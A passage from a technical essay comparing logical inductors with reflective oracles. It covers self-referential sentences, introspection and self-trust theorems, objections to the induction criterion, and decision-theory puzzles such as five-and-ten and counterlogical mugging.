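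It does so by reading the combined trader's formula before it sets the day's prices. Let *q*(*v*) be the number of shares of a sentence that the trader would buy at price *v*, with a negative number for sales. Consider the rule that moves the price from *v* to *v* + *q*(*v*), but never below 0 or above 1. At a fixed point of this rule, the trader makes no trade, buys at $1, or sells at $0. It can't profit in any of these cases, because a share is never worth more than $1 or less than $0.

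The formula involves only finitely many sentences and is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point for all their prices together. The theorem doesn't locate the fixed point, so the program tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the combined trader could gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars on day *n* in any world. It can check this because only finitely many combinations of truth values matter, and the search must succeed because fractions close enough to the fixed point will pass. Over all days, the combined trader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1, so neither it nor any trader inside it exploits the market.

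### A sentence about its own price

A technique of Kurt Gödel's lets us write a sentence χₙ that is true exactly when Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.8, that is, when the logical inductor's probability for χₙ itself on day *n* is below 0.8. This sentence plays the same role for a logical inductor as the liar machine does for a reflective oracle.

Suppose the only trader buys 0.8 − *v* shares of χₙ at price *v*. For example, it buys half a share at 0.3 and sells a tenth of a share at 0.9. The price rule moves *v* to *v* + (0.8 − *v*), which is 0.8 for every starting price. At 0.8 the trader trades nothing, so the price is stable.

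Suppose the trader buys one share at any price below 0.8 and sells one share at 0.8 or above. The rule moves every price below 0.8 up to 1 and every other price down to 0, so no price is stable. The trader would also win every bet. The sentence is true if its price is below 0.8, so a buyer gains more than 20 cents, and false otherwise, so a seller gains at least 80 cents. By waiting for each bet to settle before placing the next, the trader would gain without limit while never risking more than a dollar.

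The continuity rule excludes this trader. A permitted trader may switch from buying to selling over a narrow price range, say between 0.799 and 0.801, but at some price in that range it must do neither. Garrabrant and colleagues describe this as giving traders only finite-precision access to the prices.

Their Paradox Resistance theorem applies to the whole sequence of such sentences. For any fraction *p* strictly between 0 and 1, if each χₙ is true exactly when Pₙ(χₙ) < *p*, then Pₙ(χₙ) tends to *p*, so the price in the example tends to 0.8. They compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely it is that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, you will assign this very claim a probability below 80 percent. Being confident in the claim gives you a reason to lower your probability, and doubting it gives you a reason to raise it, so you end up very close to 80 percent.

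Each sentence is still either true or false, depending on whether its price falls just below 0.8. At a price of about 80 cents, a buyer gains about 20 cents on a true sentence and loses about 80 cents on a false one, so they break even if four sentences in five are true. If the proportion of true sentences stayed above 0.8 by a fixed margin, a trader could profit by buying steadily. Another theorem, Recurring Unbiasedness, implies that the proportion of true sentences so far comes arbitrarily close to 0.8 again and again, so if it converges, it converges to 0.8.

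However, the fraction of sentences so far that are true might not settle. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 sentences and so on, in which every sentence in a group says that the same distant digit of π is even. If nobody can predict the digits, 50 percent is the right price for each sentence. But each group outnumbers all the earlier ones combined, so the fraction rises above half after a true group and falls below half after a false one.

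A market with more computing time can price sentences about another market's prices much more accurately than that market can. *The set of logical inductors is not convex*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers sentences φₙ, each true exactly when Pₙ(φₙ) < 1/2. The market P gives them prices near 1/2. A second market uses the same algorithm, but its traders have enough time to compute P's prices, so its prices for these sentences approach their truth values. The average of the two markets' prices is about 3/4 for true sentences and 1/4 for false ones. A trader could use the average price to tell which sentences are true and profit, so the average of two logical inductors need not be a logical inductor.

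### Knowing its own beliefs and trusting later ones

Most sentences about the market's own prices are not paradoxical, and a logical inductor learns to judge them correctly. The Introspection theorem takes an efficiently generated sequence of sentences φₙ, bounds *a*ₙ and *b*ₙ that may themselves depend continuously on the prices, and margins δₙ that shrink to 0. It says that there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that:

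- If Pₙ(φₙ) lies between *a*ₙ + δₙ and *b*ₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("*a*ₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < *b*ₙ") > 1 − εₙ.
- If Pₙ(φₙ) lies below *a*ₙ − δₙ or above *b*ₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("*a*ₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < *b*ₙ") < εₙ.

So if the price of φₙ is well inside the bounds, the inductor is nearly certain that it is inside, and if the price is well outside, the inductor is nearly certain that it is not. The theorem guarantees nothing when the price is within δₙ of a bound. This gap is necessary because of paradoxical sentences such as χₙ. If the price of χₙ stayed at 0.7, the inductor would become nearly certain that the price was below 0.8. But χₙ is the claim that its own price is below 0.8, so its price would have to be near 1. Only a price very close to 0.8 avoids this conflict.

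A logical inductor also has reasonable beliefs about its own later beliefs. If *m* is a later day chosen by a rule that is easy to compute, today's price Pₙ(φₙ) approximately equals the price the inductor expects φₙ to have on day *m*, with an error that shrinks as *n* grows. The inductor therefore can't go on believing that a class of sentences is unlikely while expecting to find them likely later.

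The Self-Trust theorem is stronger. Roughly, if *p* is any probability,

Pₙ(φₙ given that Pₘ(φₙ) > *p*) is at least about *p*.

A logical inductor treats its own later confidence as good evidence. Even if it now assigns a sentence a low probability, it assigns that sentence at least about 95 percent conditional on its later probability being above 95 percent.

Read literally, this rule fails for paradoxical sentences. Let φₙ say that Pₘ(φₙ) < 0.5. If the later price turns out to be 0.5 or more, φₙ is false by definition. So, conditional on such a price, today's inductor should give φₙ a probability near 0, even though its later self gives it at least 0.5.

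Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the mistake by softening the condition. They replace "Pₘ(φₙ) > *p*" with a weight S that is 0 when the later price is *p* or less, rises steadily above *p*, and reaches 1 at *p* + δₙ. Writing Eₙ for the expected value on day *n*, and counting φₙ as 1 if true and 0 if false, the theorem says

Eₙ(φₙ × S) ≥ *p* × Eₙ(S), up to an error that shrinks to 0.

For the paradoxical sentence with *p* = 0.5, the later price is so close to 0.5 that S is almost 0. Both sides of the inequality are therefore almost 0, and it holds. The inductor gives φₙ a very low probability conditional on a later price of *exactly* 0.5, but a probability of about 0.5 conditional on a later price extremely close to 0.5. It trusts its later prices in general and can still identify where a paradox will make them unreliable.

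### What the guarantees leave out

These theorems describe how the prices of a sequence of sentences behave in the long run, and guarantee nothing about the price of a particular sentence on a particular day. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its prices are changed on finitely many days, so a market could price every sentence at 0 for a million days and still meet the criterion. When Garrabrant and colleagues say that an inductor learns a pattern "in a timely manner", they mean that the price of the *n*th sentence is nearly right on day *n* for all large enough *n*, with no limit on how large *n* must be.

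No program can compute, for every sentence φ and error ε, a day after which φ's price must stay above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. Given such a program, one could search for a proof of φ and, at the same time, for an ε and a day past the computed one on which the price was 1 − ε or lower. The proof search succeeds if φ is a theorem, and the price search succeeds if it isn't, because the price then settles below 1. This procedure would decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic, which is impossible.

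The daily prices are computable, but the algorithm is too slow to be practical. It simulates a growing list of traders and finds each day's prices by trial and error, and Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal". It also can't focus on a question of interest, because it has no way to choose what to work on next. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that faster methods can use its way of combining traders, but the theorems don't show that such approximations would keep the guarantees.

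A logical inductor also cannot always approach certainty that a true rule such as "every number has this property" holds, even as it checks more and more cases. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no method can do this if its daily beliefs are computable and become fully consistent in the limit. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, an inductor based on it learns that any particular search for a contradiction will fail, but it never approaches certainty that all such searches will.

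### Is the criterion too strong or too weak?

One objection is that a logical inductor's limiting beliefs fail the criterion, even though they have had infinite time to improve and the unfinished beliefs pass it. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a post on an online forum, shows that every market whose prices never change fails, including one fixed at a logical inductor's limiting prices.

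The proof uses a tree of sentences with 2^*m* sentences at level *m*. Exactly one sentence at each level is true, but the axioms don't settle which. Each day a trader sells what it holds and spends $1 on the next sentence in the tree. Because prices never change, it always gets its dollar back, so it never risks more than $1. The prices at level *m* add up to 1, so at least one sentence there costs no more than 2^(−*m*) dollars. When the trader reaches that sentence, its dollar buys at least 2^*m* shares, which would be worth at least 2^*m* dollars if the sentence were true. The trader's possible gains therefore have no upper limit, which counts as exploitation.

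The trader hardly seems to exploit the market, since it grows rich only briefly and in ever less probable worlds. The post concludes that the criterion is too strong and suggests two ways to weaken it. One would ignore gains made only in a set of worlds with probability 0. The other would require the trader's wealth to grow toward infinity, not just reach ever higher peaks. A commenter doubts that the second change would help. A trader could spend 2^(−*n*) dollars on the claim that *n* sentences are all true, choosing the sentences so that each share costs at most that much. In a world where all the sentences were true, it would then own at least one more winning share each day.

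In unpublished work, researchers have since developed a weaker criterion that some unchanging markets satisfy. This raises the opposite worry, because a market that never changes learns nothing and can pass only if the right answers for its deductive process are built in from the start.

The reply is to apply the criterion to a method for setting prices, and to require that the method work for *every* deductive process. Fixed prices can't do this, because one consistent theory may prove a sentence that another refutes, and no single price suits both. According to the unpublished work, any method that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm already accepts any deductive process as input. If the result holds, the choice between the two criteria matters little for a method that has to learn, but nobody has published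 the proof or its exact assumptions.

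## The two compared on computation, self-knowledge and decisions

Both constructions can handle a program that does the opposite of its prediction. With a reflective oracle, the liar machine's output is random, like a fair coin flip. A logical inductor involves no randomness, and the uncertainty is only in its prices. For example, the sentence χₙ, which is true exactly when its own price on day *n* is below 0.8, has a fixed truth value that anyone can find by running the inductor's program for long enough.

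In Matching Pennies, players who share a reflective oracle know each other's true odds of 1/2, and neither can do better. A player who relies on a logical inductor may assign probability 1/2 to each of its opponent's possible moves only because it hasn't had time to work out which one the opponent will make. An opponent with enough time to run that player's whole program would win nearly every round. However, programs on real computers are deterministic and have no reflective oracle to consult, and the logical inductor's theorems apply to these programs as they are.

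### Guarantees before the limit

A logical inductor's daily prices are computable, while a reflective oracle is not. But the prices the inductor converges to are only limit-computable, as are some reflective oracles.

The two differ in what they guarantee about intermediate guesses. At each stage, the program that approximates a reflective oracle has a table of answers that has passed a finite number of checks. Some of these answers may be badly wrong, and no theorem limits the harm to an agent that acts on them. The logical induction criterion constrains the prices at intermediate stages, so that they eventually become nearly right about easily listed theorems before those theorems are proved.

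One could try to make the oracle more realistic by limiting the running time of the machines it answers questions about. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, an online post, points out that if each machine can ask about another with a longer time limit, the chain of questions eventually has enough time to simulate anything. The post therefore puts a single limit on the whole chain.

Even a time-limited oracle is powerful. Another post, *Bounded Oracle Induction*, uses one to tell whether any assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a given logical formula, a problem with no known polynomial-time method. A machine picks an assignment at random and returns 1 if it satisfies the formula. If a satisfying assignment exists, the machine returns 1 with probability at least 2^(−*n*), and otherwise it never does. A single oracle query at the threshold 2^(−*n*−1) distinguishes the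 two cases.

### Thinking longer and trusting the result

The day number measures how long a logical inductor has been computing, and the Self-Trust theorem describes how the inductor on a given day defers to its later beliefs. An agent with a reflective oracle has no counterpart to either, because it can get the answer to any halting calculation from the oracle at once. It therefore never has an earlier and a later opinion about the same calculation.

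Wyeth and Hutter nevertheless call AIXI with a reflective oracle an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach to embedded agency. The simplest way to make AIXI predict itself is to apply its usual prior to the whole history of actions and observations. But AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the usual learning guarantees no longer hold. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for some sequences of actions, such an agent fails to learn an environment that just repeats each action back to it. They choose the actions adversarially in the proof, and nobody knows whether the agent would choose them itself. A reflective oracle avoids this problem because it makes the agent part of its own class of hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter add that a limit-computable oracle gives this version of AIXI an anytime algorithm, a better computability result than anyone has shown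 for AIXI itself.

They also name a serious limitation, which is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so "it is not clear how it treats recursive self-improvement". A program usually rewrites itself to think faster or better with the resources it has, and an agent with unlimited resources doesn't have that reason.

Researchers disagree about which problem to tackle first. A document about MIRI's research published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, describes the work on reflection as mainly a way to understand reasoning under deductive limits. Wyeth prefers to ask first how an embedded agent with unlimited computing power should act. Wyeth expects a good theory of uncertainty about computations to be very hard to find, and complains that the best current proposals outperform every polynomial-time method but take exponential time. Wyeth considers reflective oracles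 a reasonable model of agents reasoning about others of similar or lower intelligence, but accepts that the theory must eventually move beyond them.

Agents that use reflective oracles also face a question of self-trust, but about their later actions instead of their later beliefs. Wyeth describes an agent that is an excellent swimmer and wants to reach another island, but could choose to sink once it is in the water. If the agent predicts its later actions instead of planning them, it may doubt that it will swim, refuse to jump in, and never find out that it would have swum. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent behaves almost optimally if it is nearly certain that it will keep following its own decision rule, but later marked the theorem as broken. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to learn the best behaviour, whichever oracle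 they use.

### The five-and-ten problem

Good predictions don't settle how to choose. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, considers an agent that can take either $5 or $10. Let *A* be the amount it takes and let its utility be U = *A*/10. Each day the agent asks a logical inductor for the expected utility given each action. It takes the $5 if

E(U given *A* = 5) > E(U given *A* = 10),

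and the $10 otherwise. The right values are 0.5 and 1, so it should take the $10. Garrabrant shows that, with some logical inductors, the agent settles on the $5.

A bet on what happens *given* an action is void if the agent doesn't take that action, and everyone gets their money back. Suppose a trader that starts with most of the money in the market bets that the utility will be 0.5 if the agent takes the $5 and about 0 if it takes the $10. The agent acts on the resulting prices and takes the $5. The trader's bet about the $5 was accurate and its bet about the $10 is void, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. Other traders may bet that the $10 would be better, but their bets are void too, and they don't have enough money to move the price.

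The result shows only that some logical inductors mislead the agent. In a comment on the post, Sam Eisenstat explains that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often study the worst case. Eisenstat expects the problems they find this way to correspond to real ones.

A natural repair is to make the agent explore by taking any action to which the inductor assigns a probability below some small number ε. The agent can no longer take the $5 every time, because the probability of taking the $10 would then fall below ε and the rule would make it take the $10. Some bets about the $10 now pay out, so bets based on false beliefs lose money, and the agent learns to take the $10 except for about a fraction ε of the time.

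Garrabrant objects that trying a disastrous action even occasionally may do too much harm, and that an action taken to explore may have different consequences from the same action taken by choice. As an example of the second problem, suppose the agent also receives $100 multiplied by the probability that the inductor gave to its taking the $5. An agent that nearly always took the $5 would get about $105 each time, while one that nearly always took the $10 would get about $10. But the inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so exploring doesn't change that day's prediction, and the $10 always appears to be worth $5 more. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 and misses almost all of the $100 bonus.

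The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. The opponent can't predict the agent's exploratory defections, so the agent gains from them. The agent learns to defect, and its opponent learns to expect defection.

Another commenter replies that the five-and-ten problem comes from the approximation, not from the ideal that the inductor approximates. Agents that can look up what is provable don't need an exploration rule. Eisenstat agrees that a small change to the inductor solves this example. The rule U = *A*/10 has a short proof, so an inductor that gives proved sentences probability 1 and respects simple logic must expect a utility of 1 given *A* = 10. But Eisenstat says Garrabrant's real target is the case where the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalize from experience, and the change doesn't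 help there.

### What the oracle agent is given

The 2015 agent with a reflective oracle takes the $10 without difficulty, but only because its designers supply the machine W, and W(10) returns a utility of 1. The five-and-ten problem is about how an agent could work out that utility for itself.

The choice of W also explains why these agents play Nash equilibria. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is worth 2/3 to each player, mutual defection is worth 1/3, defecting against a cooperator is worth 1, and cooperating against a defector is worth 0. Action 1 is cooperation and action 0 is defection. The standard W changes the agent's own action and lets the other player run as usual. If the other player cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 2*q*/3 and defecting is worth 2*q*/3 + 1/3. The machine E, which compares the two actions, therefore returns 1 with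 probability (−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3. Because this is below 1/2, the oracle returns 0 and the agent defects, even against an exact copy of itself.

If W also changes the copy's action, cooperating is worth 2/3 and defecting 1/3, so E returns 1 with probability 2/3 and the agent cooperates. The oracle is the same in both cases, so mutual defection comes from the causal decision theory that the designers built into W, not from the oracle. But the second version of W is no easier to obtain, because someone has to know which parts of the world are copies of the agent.

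### Choosing a policy before doing the calculation

Garrabrant's second obstacle arises even if the agent knows exactly what its actions lead to. Counterlogical mugging is a well-known example. A trustworthy predictor tells an agent that, before calculating the trillionth digit of π, it planned to pay the agent $100 if the digit was odd, provided that the agent would have handed over $10 if the digit had been even. The digit turns out to be even, and the predictor asks for the $10.

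Before anyone has done the calculation, a policy of paying is worth (100 − 10)/2 = $45 on average. Afterwards, paying loses $10 and gains nothing. If the predictor had tossed a coin instead, updateless decision theory would give a clear answer. The agent chooses the policy that looked best before it learned the outcome and sticks to it. This works because a Bayesian agent's current beliefs are its original beliefs updated on the evidence, so it can always go back to those original beliefs.

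A logical inductor has no such starting point. Its later prices do not come from updating its earlier ones, and its early prices for a distant digit may be arbitrary. It is also unclear how far back the agent should go. Few people would pay if the bet were about the third digit of π, which they already know is 4.

Garrabrant's formal version uses a hidden bit *b* that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent knows the bit. A more powerful predictor doesn't, but it can foresee even the agent's exploration. The agent takes $5 or $10 as before, and if *b* = 1 it also gets $100 times the predictor's probability that it would take the $5 if *b* were 0. The best policy is to take the $5 when *b* = 0 and the $10 when *b* = 1, which earns (5 + 110)/2 = $57.50 on average. But when *b* = 0 the agent gains nothing by taking the $5, and when *b* = 1 it can't change what it would have done if *b* were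 0. So it learns to take the $10 almost every time and earns about $10. Before learning the bit, the agent would want to replace its own decision rule, which Garrabrant takes as a bad sign for the rule.

An agent with a reflective oracle can get the digit of π in a few queries, so it never has a period of ignorance to reason from. The counterlogical mugging puzzle about that digit therefore doesn't arise. This avoids the puzzle rather than solving it, because the theory leaves out limited reasoning.

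### Evidential agents with an oracle

Meulemans and colleagues replace the causal rule with evidential decision theory, under which an agent chooses the act it would most like to learn it had taken. Their agents treat their own choices as evidence about which universe they live in, and therefore about what similar agents will do.

In one example, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each gives a prior probability α to this hypothesis, and 1 − α to the hypothesis that the other is an independent player drawn from a range of possible strategies. Let *mₖ* be the probability that a strategy drawn from this range defects in the first *k* rounds against a defector. After *k* rounds of mutual defection, the odds that the other is a copy are

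α to (1 − α)*mₖ*.

Mutual defection is evidence for the copy hypothesis because copies always match, whereas independent players match only by chance. With the payoffs used above, cooperating becomes the better choice once the copy hypothesis is more likely than the independent one. For example, if α is 0.3, the agents defect until *mₖ* falls below about 0.43, then cooperate forever. If *mₖ* never falls below 0.5, they defect forever.

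Evidential agents cooperate with their copies only if they start with a strong enough belief that such copies exist. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this belief is reasonable because a universe with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents. They prove that a prior favouring short descriptions links some agents closely with their environments, whichever programming language one uses to measure length. The theorem doesn't show that the link is strong enough to produce cooperation in a particular game.

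Evidential reasoning also leaves the five-and-ten problem unsolved. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents have to learn their rewards, any deterministic behaviour can be a best response to some set of beliefs that experience never contradicts. They add that evidential agents may be more prone to this trap, because such an agent can believe that departing from its habits would be evidence that it lives in a bad universe. They suggest Thompson sampling as a possible solution, but warn that random exploration can put the agent in a state where it can no longer affect anything.

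Wyeth's evidential agent uses a reflective oracle to predict its actions and observations together. It doesn't assume that it controls its later actions, so it can learn, for example, that radiation in a certain room makes it malfunction. Wyeth had not yet studied how it plays against copies, and expected this would need a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle. Another open question is what happens when the agent reads its own source code and becomes almost certain of its next action. It never gives any action probability 0, so it can still estimate what would follow from each alternative, but the estimates may be unreliable.

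### The reflective universal inductor

Meulemans and colleagues also offer an alternative to the reflective oracle. It answers queries about a single predictor, ρ, the reflective universal inductor, whereas a reflective oracle answers queries about any machine that uses it. Given the bits seen so far, a machine can query whether ρ assigns a probability above *p* to the next bit being 1. As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random only if that probability equals *p*.

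The predictor ρ is a weighted average of the predictions of all machines that can query this oracle, with more weight on simpler machines. The definition is circular, because ρ depends on the machines, the machines depend on the oracle, and the oracle depends on ρ. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent solution exists, though there may be more than one.

A version of the liar machine shows how this differs from a reflective oracle. Before writing each bit, the machine M queries the oracle on whether ρ gives 1 a probability above 1/2, then writes 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Whenever ρ's probability for 1 is not exactly 1/2, M writes the bit with the lower probability, so ρ is off by more than 1/2. This can happen only finitely often, because M is one of the machines in the average and ρ's predictions about it must become accurate in the long run. From some point on,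 ρ must give exactly 1/2, and the oracle's answers must approach a fair coin toss. A reflective oracle has to be right about M from the start, but ρ can be wrong at first because M is only one hypothesis among many.

The new construction's main advantage over a reflective oracle is in how it handles machines that run forever without producing output. A reflective oracle arbitrarily assigns their missing probability to 0 or 1, which affects the predictions of any agent that averages over machines. The new construction does not count the missing probability.

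This has two drawbacks. All agents must have the same prior, because the prior is part of ρ, whereas agents with a reflective oracle can have different ones. For each bit it writes, a machine must also fix a limit on its number of queries before making any. An agent therefore can't plan over an infinite future, although it can look further ahead and calculate more accurately as time goes on. The new oracle is no more computable in practice, and all the agents still have to share it. Meulemans and colleagues describe the result as "precomputed consistency".

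In an online discussion of the paper, Wyeth described the reflective universal inductor as halfway between prediction with reflective oracles and logical induction. Wyeth did not elaborate, but the construction clearly resembles both. As in logical induction, many competing strategies contribute to a single set of probabilities, questions about the system's beliefs are questions about those probabilities, and the probabilities become accurate only in the long run. As with a reflective oracle, the answers come from an uncomputable device that avoids contradiction by answering at random when there is a tie. Unlike a logical inductor, the system has no way to improve its estimate of a fixed calculation by computing for another day.

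*Bounded Oracle Induction* rebuilds logical induction with a time-limited reflective oracle. Its market assigns probabilities to strings of bits that stand for the truth values of sentences. Each trader predicts that the true string meets some condition. The market's probabilities are defined as an average, over all traders, of those same probabilities updated on each trader's condition. This definition is circular, and the oracle supplies a consistent solution. According to the post, no trader within the time limit can exploit the market. Whether the market has all the other properties of a logical inductor depends on an unproved conjecture that certain traders in the original proofs still work if they never risk more than $1 a day.
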